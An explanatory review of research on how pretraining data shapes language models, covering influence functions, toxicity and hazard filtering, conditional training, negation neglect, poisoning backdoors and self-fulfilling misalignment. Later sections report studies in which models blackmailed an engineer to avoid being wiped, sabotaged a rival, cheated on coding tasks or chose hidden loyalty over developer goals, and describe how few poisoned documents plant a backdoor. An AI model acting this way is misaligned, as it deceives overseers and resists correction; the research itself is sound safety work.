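It would be far too expensive to retrain a large model once for every document. Influence functions estimate what would happen instead. The idea is to ask how the trained model would change if one document had counted slightly more in the training loss, and how that change would affect a particular answer. For a document x, the estimate is

influence = −(gradient of the answer's log probability) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on x)

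A gradient here lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would move before the rest of the training data pulled them back. Suppose a model has one weight and H is 2. Raising the weight increases the answer's log probability at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the loss on the document at a rate of 0.4. The influence is −0.5 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.1, which is positive, so the document made the answer more likely.

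In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to study two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they chose 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that needed simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points. They then ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each of the model's answers.

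The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they contained the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents with answers to individual steps, but these documents weren't especially influential.

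The influential documents for math problems usually showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about slopes, they included a JavaScript function that computes the slope from two points, and a multiple-choice exercise whose answer was the formula. Material from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, was ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the whole sample. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others with different numbers. This pattern mostly disappeared for similar-looking questions that required no reasoning, so the resemblance between the slope questions doesn't fully explain it.

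These results suggest that the models learned methods from text that demonstrates them. This doesn't contradict Razeghi and colleagues' findings, since a model could learn a method and still apply it more reliably to numbers that were common in its training data.

The estimates rest on many approximations. The matrix H is too large to use directly for these models, so Ruis and colleagues approximate it, treat the layers as independent and leave out the attention weights. Ranking documents across the full training set for even one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample. They admit that the most influential documents for reasoning might be rare ones outside the sample, but think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. In a smaller test, they removed the most influential documents from a set used for later training and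 trained again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. They describe their results as evidence rather than proof, which seems fair.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes an approach that takes less compute. It trains one copy of the model to make an output more likely and another to make it less likely, then looks for training documents that the two copies predict differently. The estimates agreed closely with the results of retraining models from scratch. If this holds for large models, influence estimates could become much more trustworthy. They may still not help developers choose what to train on next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the documents that influenced a model most in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on now.

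### Where counting and removal disagree

Counting text can suggest a false cause or miss a real one. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) counted how often matching phrases from questions and their answers appear in the same document in the Pile. They checked whether models gave higher probabilities to answers whose phrases often appear alongside the question's phrases. The relationship was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for MMLU and not significant for translation.

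Despite this result, translation does depend a lot on bilingual text, as Shao and colleagues' removal experiment shows. Both results make sense if parallel documents teach a general skill. A model that has learned to translate from thesis abstracts can use the skill on phrases that never appeared together in training, so the counts for those phrases won't predict how well it translates them. With trivia, there is no general skill to learn, so a model needs to have read the fact.

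Influence estimates can also miss documents that matter mainly as a group. If 1,000 pages explain how to calculate a slope, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each may get a low score, even though removing all 1,000 could destroy the model's ability to do it. The estimates are designed for small changes to single documents, so adding them up isn't a reliable way to predict the effect of a large change.

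Removal and retraining give the best evidence of cause, but they take so much compute that the models are small and the runs few. Shao and colleagues trained one model for each setting, and Qorib and colleagues ran each experiment once. Single runs are a weakness because translation scores can be very unstable. Huang and colleagues' model trained only on joined documents had a BLEU score of 0.2 after 80 billion tokens and 14.2 after 120 billion. The removal result for translation probably holds anyway, since the drop was large in all six directions and parallel text reversed most of it each time. The one-point difference between the HAPAX and normal models on ordinary prompts could easily be due to chance.

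Shao and colleagues' models had only 1.35 billion weights, and the larger HAPAX model had 2.8 billion. Grosse and colleagues, cited by Ruis and colleagues, found that larger models draw on text less directly related to their answers. A much larger model might therefore need fewer explicit translations to learn to translate, or learn more from code-switched text than these small models did.

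## Experiments that remove, add or label undesirable text

Researchers found out what models learned from bilingual pages by removing those pages and training again. The same method works for unwanted text. In controlled pretraining, researchers train otherwise matched models from scratch on corpora that differ in one chosen way, then compare what the models learned. The comparison can also show what else a model loses when developers remove the unwanted text.

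### Dropping or rewriting toxic sentences

Trhlik and colleagues tried this on the BabyLM corpus, the 100 million words behind the small models in their comparison of stereotype scores. Much of it is speech to children, children's books and subtitles, but classifiers still rated 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful. The researchers trained the same small model on four versions of the corpus:

- the original
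- one without the toxic sentences
- one in which Llama 3.3 70B had rewritten the toxic sentences while keeping their meaning
- one without an equal number of harmless sentences

Dropping the toxic sentences significantly reduced the average bias score on two stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and slightly worsened the model's grammar and world knowledge. Dropping harmless sentences instead hurt these abilities as much but reduced bias less. This control matters because a model can score better on these benchmarks just by becoming worse at language.

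Rewriting slightly improved the model's abilities but reduced bias surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that rewriting with Llama added that model's style and biases to the corpus. The rewriting was also supposed to preserve meaning, so biased claims about groups may have remained in politer wording. The model trained on this corpus predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, so the sizes of these effects may differ for next-token prediction.

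Rewriting looks better when the test measures abuse instead of stereotypes. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite hate speech while a smaller model, trained on hate speech, helped identify words to avoid. They sampled several rewrites of each text, kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similarity to the original, and trained existing models further on the selected rewrites. For GPT2-XL, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations fell from 0.42 to 0.18. However, the same classifier helped choose the rewrites and scored the final outputs, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

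A developer can also add text to correct an imbalance. For every sentence with a gendered word, Trhlik and colleagues added a copy with the gender switched, which made the corpus 59% larger. If 80 of 100 sentences about nurses use "she" and 20 use "he", the enlarged corpus has 100 of each. The model learned more slowly at first but ended up nearly as capable as the original model and clearly less biased. Adding copies of random sentences instead reduced bias only a little.

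### Removing a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning a subject. They chose biological knowledge related to weapons and measured it with questions that are harmless in themselves. Their models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in midtraining.

The stronger of their two filters dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in midtraining. The weaker filter used a classifier to recheck the midtraining documents flagged by the blocklist, and kept about half of them.

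The standard test for this knowledge is seriously flawed because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, close to the 50% at which the researchers stopped training their unfiltered model. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology.

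The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. Anyone can train a public model further, and a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. They could answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read about them.

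O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with false information about the subject during midtraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text made the models better at exploiting clues in the test.

### Removing single tokens

Dropping about one document in twelve to remove one subject discards a lot of harmless text, and it can still miss short passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, which learned some French from scraps of it in its training data. One page in their data is about growing vegetables in water and briefly mentions salmonella. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole page, but a token filter can remove just the few words about disease.

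One experiment used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and aimed to preserve the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. A classifier labelled every token as medical or not, and the training loss excluded the medical ones. As in the HAPAX experiment, the model still read these tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. A stricter version replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder.

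Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown, meaning how many times more computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with the stricter token filtering. The slowdown grew with model size.

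Measuring only loss could exaggerate the effect of filtering, because the method directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens. But the largest filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". The filtered models' scores fell slightly in biology and hardly at all in other subjects.

The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers added more labelling errors on purpose, filtering quickly became less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more tokens, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

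### Why some toxic text can help

A model that knows little about a subject could be harder to control, because it has to recognise something in order to avoid it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that toxicity filters made models worse at detecting toxicity. Filtering for quality also made models worse at identifying toxic text, and made them more likely to write it.

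Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data of Olmo-1B. They trained each version on the same roughly 20 billion tokens from C4, the filtered web corpus, plus enough text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried to make the models less toxic, for example by steering their activations or by preference training. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text as a check for damage to the models.

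| Training text and later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Clean, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
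| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Adding 4chan data made the base model more toxic, as the theory predicts, but also made its toxicity easier to reduce. The rows for weak steering and preference training are the most convincing, because the losses in each pair are nearly equal. Strong steering lowered toxicity further but did more damage to the model trained on 4chan. Training on good example responses benefited very little from the toxic text (ToxiGen scores were 39.3 with clean data and 37.6 with 10% 4chan). When 4chan made up more than 10% of the data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

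Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store rare concepts. A network with more concepts than dimensions has to give some of them overlapping directions. For a concept with direction vᵢ (of length one), they define entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

which is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. In a tiny transformer, a pattern that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which dropped sharply when they added more examples. If toxicity shares a direction with something useful, steering against it will damage both. In Olmo-1B, probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate in the model trained with 4chan text, which is consistent with this.

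The experiment has no control like the harmless sentences in the BabyLM study. It kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall. The extra text alone seems unlikely to explain such large differences in toxicity, but adding an equal amount of neutral text instead would have shown whether it did. The benefit also depends on someone applying the treatment, since anyone who uses the base model untreated gets the most toxic version.

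### Facts and habits

Rathi and Radford got a different result for medicine when they trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with the stricter token filtering refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

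Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Such a model was worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, since it had been trained on neither. Toxic text doesn't stand out in this way, because people can write an insult entirely in common words.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing text works better against knowledge than against propensities. A precise fact may appear in only a few documents, so removing them can leave a model ignorant of it, while a propensity such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular document. This hypothesis fits both sets of results, though the researchers formed it after seeing them. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as a stereotype, which is partly a belief about a group and partly a way of talking about it.

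### Whose text the filters discard

These experiments compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, but don't show whether the filters removed the right text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl, a large public web archive. One was the list of sexual words that developers used to filter C4, the dataset that Li and colleagues treated as clean text.

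Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual-word list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It caught 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how likely a filter is to remove a typical sentence about a transgender person, but they are better evidence of how the filters differ. The sexual-word list caught 99.3% of the flagged sentences mentioning Central Americans, while the two classifiers caught 8.1% and 0.4%. A list of racist and misogynist slurs caught transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

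Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged, including one that described scraping the skin to examine a wart. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary web text. But a word list cannot distinguish pornography from sex education, and a filter that removes both leaves the model with less ordinary text about the people who appear in them.

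### Labelling text instead of removing it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the undesirable text and labelled it. In their method, conditional training, a program uses a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and puts a "good" or "bad" tag before it. The model learns to predict text given these tags, and it starts from the "good" tag when generating text.

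An ordinary model has to average over good and bad sentences, but conditional training lets the user choose between them with a tag. Suppose 2% of the sentences after some opening are abusive, and the classifier tags nine out of ten of those as bad. Of every 1,000 sentences, about 982 are then tagged good, and only 2 of those, or 0.2%, are abusive. A perfect predictor would therefore write abuse about a tenth as often after the "good" tag as an ordinary model would, even though the classifier misses some abuse.

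The researchers trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the models' text was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with tags. Adding the tags only late, in up to 1.6 billion tokens of further training, was much less effective than using them from the start. The researchers ran the same comparison for personal information and for Python code that breaks a style guide. Of the methods they tried, conditional training, which uses the tags, offered the best overall compromise between avoiding unwanted text and staying close to GPT-3's predictions, which they used as a rough measure of ability. Filtering did better only at avoiding style errors.

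The classifier that tagged the training text also scored the results, so the scores partly measure how well the models learned its judgements. The comparison with filtering isn't entirely fair either, because Korbak and colleagues tagged single sentences but filtered whole documents, and the medical experiments suggest that finer filtering would have worked better. After conditional training, the model can still write abuse when given the "bad" tag, which is a problem if strangers can choose the tag.

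Korbak and colleagues also found that tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging a whole document. This may partly explain why a single Wikipedia label did so little to make CTRL's output less abusive when the model was given half a sentence to continue.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) combines harmfulness tags with recontextualised data, which is harmful web text that a model has rewritten to put it in a safer context. It also adds examples of refusals and text for moral education. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the paper found that models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to attack with certain prompts than unfiltered models, even after both had safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models themselves, the filtered versions weren't consistently better at resisting further training on harmful material, unlike their own models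 filtered for biology. These results support the case for giving a model some harmful material in a suitable context, at least for habits.

### When a model ignores the label

Labelling a claim as false can also fail almost completely to stop a model from learning it as true. In 2026, researchers generated documents reporting that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Before and after each report, they added several sentences warning that the story was false. They then further trained a large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on these documents, and did the same for five other invented claims. The share of answers that treated the claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% after training without the warnings. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead, the share was 15.3%. The model could evidently use the warnings when they were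 in its prompt, but training on the documents still taught it the claims. The researchers call this negation neglect.

The wording of the warning made a large difference. When the warning also gave the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, the share fell to 39.9%. When the sentences themselves denied the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the share was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. *gabeorosan's shortform* describes a small, informal follow-up in which plain denials had little effect, but naming a known fiction author as the source, or quoting a credible expert who called the document false, worked significantly better.

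The training loss may explain how negation neglect and conditional training can both occur. If abuse follows some opening in 5% of cases in Korbak and colleagues' training text, always after the "bad" tag, a model that ignores the tags can at best give abuse a probability of 5% every time, for an expected loss of 0.20 nats. A model that uses the tags can reduce this loss to zero. Training therefore favors using the tags, since the corpus contains many sentences with each one.

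The documents about Ed Sheeran provide no such contrast, because the warning and the claim always appear together. A model can therefore predict the documents equally well by learning that the claim appears after warnings or by learning it as a plain fact. The researchers checked this with a claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They added training examples that made a smaller Qwen model deny the claim when asked, and its loss on the documents was 1.12, the same as without those examples. When they removed the examples and continued training, the model soon returned to the simpler solution of treating the claim as true.

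The two experiments also tested their models differently. Korbak and colleagues put the "good" tag in the prompt. In the other experiment, the prompt was a question, such as who won the 100 metres, with no warning that the answer would be false. Even a model that had linked the claim to the warning would have to apply that link without a cue in the prompt.

For this reason, recontextualising data by rewriting what the sentences say should be safer than putting a disclaimer above the original. The danger applies to behaviour as well as facts. When the researchers trained a smaller model on conversations labelled as examples of bad behaviour, it began to behave in the same way, though not every model they tried did. But all these results come from further training on a narrow set of documents. In ordinary pretraining, a model that learned Harry Potter's adventures as history would be bad at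 predicting the many pages that treat them as fiction, so training would push it more strongly to distinguish fiction from history.

### How much text it takes

No filter catches everything, so it matters how much unwanted text gets through. Researchers have studied this with poisoning, which means deliberately adding harmful documents to the training text.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on partly poisoned data, then post-trained them to be helpful and harmless. They tested four attacks meant to make a model's output useless, change what it states as fact, get past its refusals or extract its prompts. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The simplest attack, which made output useless,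 persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a larger corpus doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison, although these percentages suggest it would. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly the same. The largest corpus was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the same number of documents made up a share about one forty-third as large. They found the same pattern when they added the poisoned documents in later training.

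This is consistent with the theory, in which a model learns how often a word appears in a particular context. It learns "she" for 80% of nurses because of the share of sentences about nurses that use it. Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. If the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, nearly everything the model can learn about what follows it comes from the poisoned documents, however large the rest of the corpus is.

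Adding a few hundred stereotyped sentences about nurses to millions of others would make almost no difference. Filtering out 90% of such sentences should therefore weaken the association a good deal, because the rest would be a small share of all the sentences about nurses. But if a rare trigger appears in a very large corpus, enough documents containing it may remain after the same 90% cut to teach the model the associated behaviour in full.

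## Whether text about AI shapes how AI systems behave

Web text includes many stories and essays about machines that lie to their makers or resist shutdown. Developers train a language model on this text and then tell it that it is an AI, often in the first line of the prompt. According to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, that line should make the model more likely to act as AIs in the training text tend to act. If those AIs misbehave, the model may too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against what developers and users want, such as by deceiving them.

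This could happen even if most text about AI is favourable. Suppose AIs behave well on 95% of the pages that mention them, but resist in 60% of the stories where someone tries to shut them down, perhaps because resistance makes the plot more interesting. A good predictor will give resistance a probability of 60% whenever the prompt describes a shutdown.

Claude Opus 4's remark about a secret paperclip goal suggests that models can draw on stories about AI when the prompt contains hints of them. To find out whether these stories affect behaviour more generally, researchers have to change the stories in the training data and retrain the model.

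### Four models with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. There were four main versions:

- **Unfiltered:** The training text included whatever the web has to say about AI.
- **Filtered:** A blocklist removed about 9% of documents. It caught any document that named a fictional AI such as HAL 9000, an AI company or a technical term such as "transformer", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills".
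- **Misaligned documents added:** About 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents, such as news articles and film summaries, in which an AI does the wrong thing.
- **Aligned documents added:** The same share came from documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and does the right thing.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The researchers wrote their synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

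Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column gives the rate after post-training, using a prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
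|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

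The aligned documents had by far the largest effect among the four main models, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. The evidence that misaligned documents do harm is weaker. The rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51%, but random choice would give 50%, so the rise could mean that the model had become more confused. The rate did not rise on the held-out questions. The models that received the misaligned documents late are better evidence, because they chose the misaligned option well over half the time even on held-out questions, which confusion can't explain.

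Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the one that received them only in midtraining. Both had the same midtraining text, but the first had already trained on ten times as many misaligned tokens as midtraining contained. Its rate of misaligned choices fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. They could do only one training run per mixture, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

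### What the filtered model shows

The drop from 45% to 31% is the only result here about text that people wrote, so it is the most direct evidence on whether existing stories cause harm. But the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, both positive and negative, and many documents on software, biology and military affairs, so the result can't show that stories about evil machines caused the difference.

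Some of the drop could also come from the order of the options. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to answer by position, which would pull its score towards 50%. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. To raise its score from 31% to 45% this way, a model would have to answer 74% of the questions by position alone, and it would then pick the first option 87% of the time. For most prompts, the base models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time.

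### After post-training

All the models went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 preference comparisons. Afterwards, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training, much as training on text from 4chan made toxicity easier to reduce. But the two models that received the misaligned documents late did worse than the unfiltered one, so timing seems to matter a lot.

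The aligned documents still helped after post-training, though average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points. However, two public models of similar size that hadn't trained on these documents, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, scored 8% and 13% with the same prompt. Ordinary training can evidently reach similar scores on this test, so the documents might add less to a stronger training process. The documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers trained the models further on narrow sets of bad advice.

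The documents may work mainly because they resemble the test. In the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter guessed that this explains much of the effect, and was surprised that more general stories about good AIs didn't work better. Those stories, which included a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, lowered the misalignment rate much less than the documents written around the questions did, even though the researchers used about 880 million tokens of the stories. Testing on held-out questions only partly answers the objection, because those questions have the same two-option format and cover similar dilemmas.

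### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested some of the same documents in more realistic situations. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on as many misaligned ones, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

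As expected, the models trained on the aligned documents did best on the two-option questions, and those trained on the misaligned documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-weight models, and smaller still on the held-out questions.

The researchers then ran seven chat tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to lead models into deception, and another checked whether a model would remove safety checks to reach a target. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, while the other did better on a set of difficult dilemmas about human well-being.

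Both of these models did at least as well as the third version on every chat test. This suggests that training on documents about alignment helped somewhat, however the AI in them behaved. OpenAI proposes that the documents made alignment more salient, so the models learned good behaviour more efficiently in later training. The documents could also have made the models better at recognising tests, which would raise their scores without making them safer, but the researchers didn't check for this.

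In the agent tests, models could secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The three models did not differ significantly on average across these tests.

### Claude's blackmail

Anthropic used a different method and found evidence that text about AI does affect how models behave. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. In one test scenario, an AI with access to company email learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he left them running.

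Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Training for other purposes, such as coding, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training data consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model didn't use tools such as email. In a related test, where the model could sabotage a rival's cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude". Safety training had apparently taught the model how the character called Claude behaves, and this carried over only partly to AIs with other names.

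The researchers then tried to change the model's default behaviour. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written set of principles for the model, and then on generic conversations. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though the stories were plainly fictional and not specifically about blackmail. A larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

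To test whether the effect lasts, Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model. Those that had trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage to the end. They cite the run as evidence against the first two explanations, since even the version without these documents behaved better as training went on. This is weak evidence against the second explanation, because the run used only tasks that target harmlessness and so couldn't have shown whether training on coding tasks caused the blackmail.

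### Whether the cure shows the cause

Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, quotes a stronger claim the company made on X, that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't establish this, because good stories could lower the blackmail rate even if stories about evil AI hadn't raised it.

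Other kinds of training also reduced misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, fell from 22% to about 1%. The AI never faces temptation itself in these conversations, and they contain no stories about AI. The success of a type of training doesn't show what caused the misbehaviour. If it did, this result would be equally good evidence that the cause was a lack of practice at giving advice.

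OpenAI's blackmail test seems to weaken the inference further. The model trained on aligned documents did best, but the one trained on misaligned documents also did substantially better than the model trained on neither. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any text that discusses such dilemmas. Anthropic compared training on its stories only with training on no extra documents, so its results can't separate the effect of good behaviour in the stories from the effect of their subject.

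The model could also have learned blackmail from text about people. Thrillers and news reports describe many people who use a secret to save themselves, and the emails about Kyle read like the start of such a plot. The result with different names fits this explanation and the one about evil AIs equally well, since it shows only that safety training was tied to the name Claude.

Anthropic's explanation that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail is plausible, and the filtering result from Tice and colleagues gives it some support, but nobody has yet shown that it is correct. A direct test would be to remove those stories from the pretraining text, train a capable model from scratch and put it in the blackmail scenario. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, but their models were too weak for such a scenario, and Anthropic ran the scenario without removing any text.

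### Why the results differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini | Claude Sonnet and Haiku models |
| When the documents came | Throughout pretraining, or late | After pretraining | After pretraining |
| Amount of text | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion if late | 0.34 billion tokens | 0.014 billion tokens in the first story experiment, more later |
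| Later training | Conversations and preferences, with some safety data | Reasoning, with no safety data | Conversations, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Tests | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chats and agent tasks | Simulated agent tasks and broader alignment tests |
| Benefit of aligned documents | Large | Clear only on similar questions and blackmail | Large |

The studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. OpenAI reproduced the effect on the two-option questions and also found a benefit from the aligned documents in its blackmail test, which uses a scenario similar to Anthropic's. The main disagreement is over whether the benefit extends to a wide range of realistic situations.

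A shortage of text doesn't explain OpenAI's weak results very well, because Anthropic got a significant improvement from about 1/24 as many tokens. Timing doesn't explain them either, since both companies added their documents after pretraining, and the smaller models responded strongly to late documents.

The documents' content is a better candidate. OpenAI used accounts of AIs making the right choice in particular dilemmas. Anthropic's documents described Claude's character and principles, and many of its stories narrated the reasons for a decision. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026), researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a well-behaved Gemini, which improved its behaviour on most of the four kinds of unfamiliar safety test. Many weeks of earlier attempts had failed, producing models that could list the desired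 traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The researchers suspect that starting from a description that explained how to weigh the traits against each other helped, but they didn't test this separately.

The documents may not have to be convincing. One worry is that a model could recognise them as invented and disregard them. A commenter in the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire* proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic, and cites a finding by Slocum and colleagues that the reliability of a document's source made little or no difference. Anthropic's success with obvious fiction also suggests that the documents need not be convincing, as does the finding that models can learn a document's claims despite warnings that they are false.

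The later training also differed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, and most alignment scores rose during this stage whichever documents the model had been trained on. That could have evened out the differences between the three models.

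In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the training method more directly. They invented a harbour where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a model on documents about AIs that follow the charter, and then on voyages where both rules give the same answer. On voyages where the rules disagree, the documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points when the second step used example answers, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

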